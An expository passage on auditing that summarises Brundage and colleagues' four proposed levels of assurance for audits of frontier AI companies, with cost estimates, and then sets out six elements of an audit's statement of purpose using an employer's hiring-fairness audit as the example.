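Two audits with the same subject may also need different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that the reason for auditing a frontier AI company affects how certain the auditor has to be. A business might use an audit to help decide whether to buy a product. A government might use one to verify that a rival country is keeping an AI safety agreement, and would have to assume that the rival might cheat. A single standard for both would be too weak for the government or needlessly expensive for the business.

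They propose four levels of assurance. The costs in the table are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What she could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spends a few weeks or months testing one system, with some internal information | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months examining systems and documents and interviewing staff | Problems in areas she did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
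| 3 | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Monitors it continuously, checks its hardware and makes surprise inspections with other independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At the lowest level, an auditor might reliably find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal but miss almost every deliberate deception, so her miss rate depends on which she is looking for. This level relies largely on black-box testing, so the proposal treats such tests as adequate for some purposes and not others. Stephen Casper is one of the paper's many listed authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it.

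In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable, and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but otherwise did not try to settle which systems need which level. Knowing the motive for an audit narrows the choice of level, but somebody still has to weigh the cost of a deeper audit against the harm that a mistake could do. The levels also can't be used to rank audits that address different questions. An auditor could establish with very high assurance that a company had not hidden a training run and still know nothing about whether its model treats job applicants fairly.

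### What a statement of purpose has to contain

The disputes above suggest six things an auditor should write down. The table applies them to an employer that wants to know whether its hiring process overlooks capable women.

| Element | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Version 4 of the scoring program and the recruiters who can overrule it | The auditor tests the software alone, as two of the DNA laboratories did |
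| Property | The chance that a capable applicant gets an interview | People treat a proof about the code as evidence about outcomes |
| Population | Everyone who applied for a warehouse job in 2026 | Readers apply the result to other applicants, or to attacks that nobody has tried |
| Comparison | Women and men who pass the same practical test | Critics and defenders control for different things |
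| Standard | The women's rate is at least 90 per cent of the men's, allowing for chance | The auditor can call any result "as expected" |
| Who acts | The head of recruitment, who must correct the process before the next hiring round | Nobody has the power to respond, or the response comes too late to be lawful |

Some of these entries are open to argument. A union might want to include people the advertisement discouraged from applying, and an employment lawyer might question the practical test or the figure of 90 per cent. They can argue about these before anyone knows the results if the auditor publishes the statement first. If publishing it would let the employer prepare for the audit, the auditor can instead give a dated copy to someone independent and release it with her findings.
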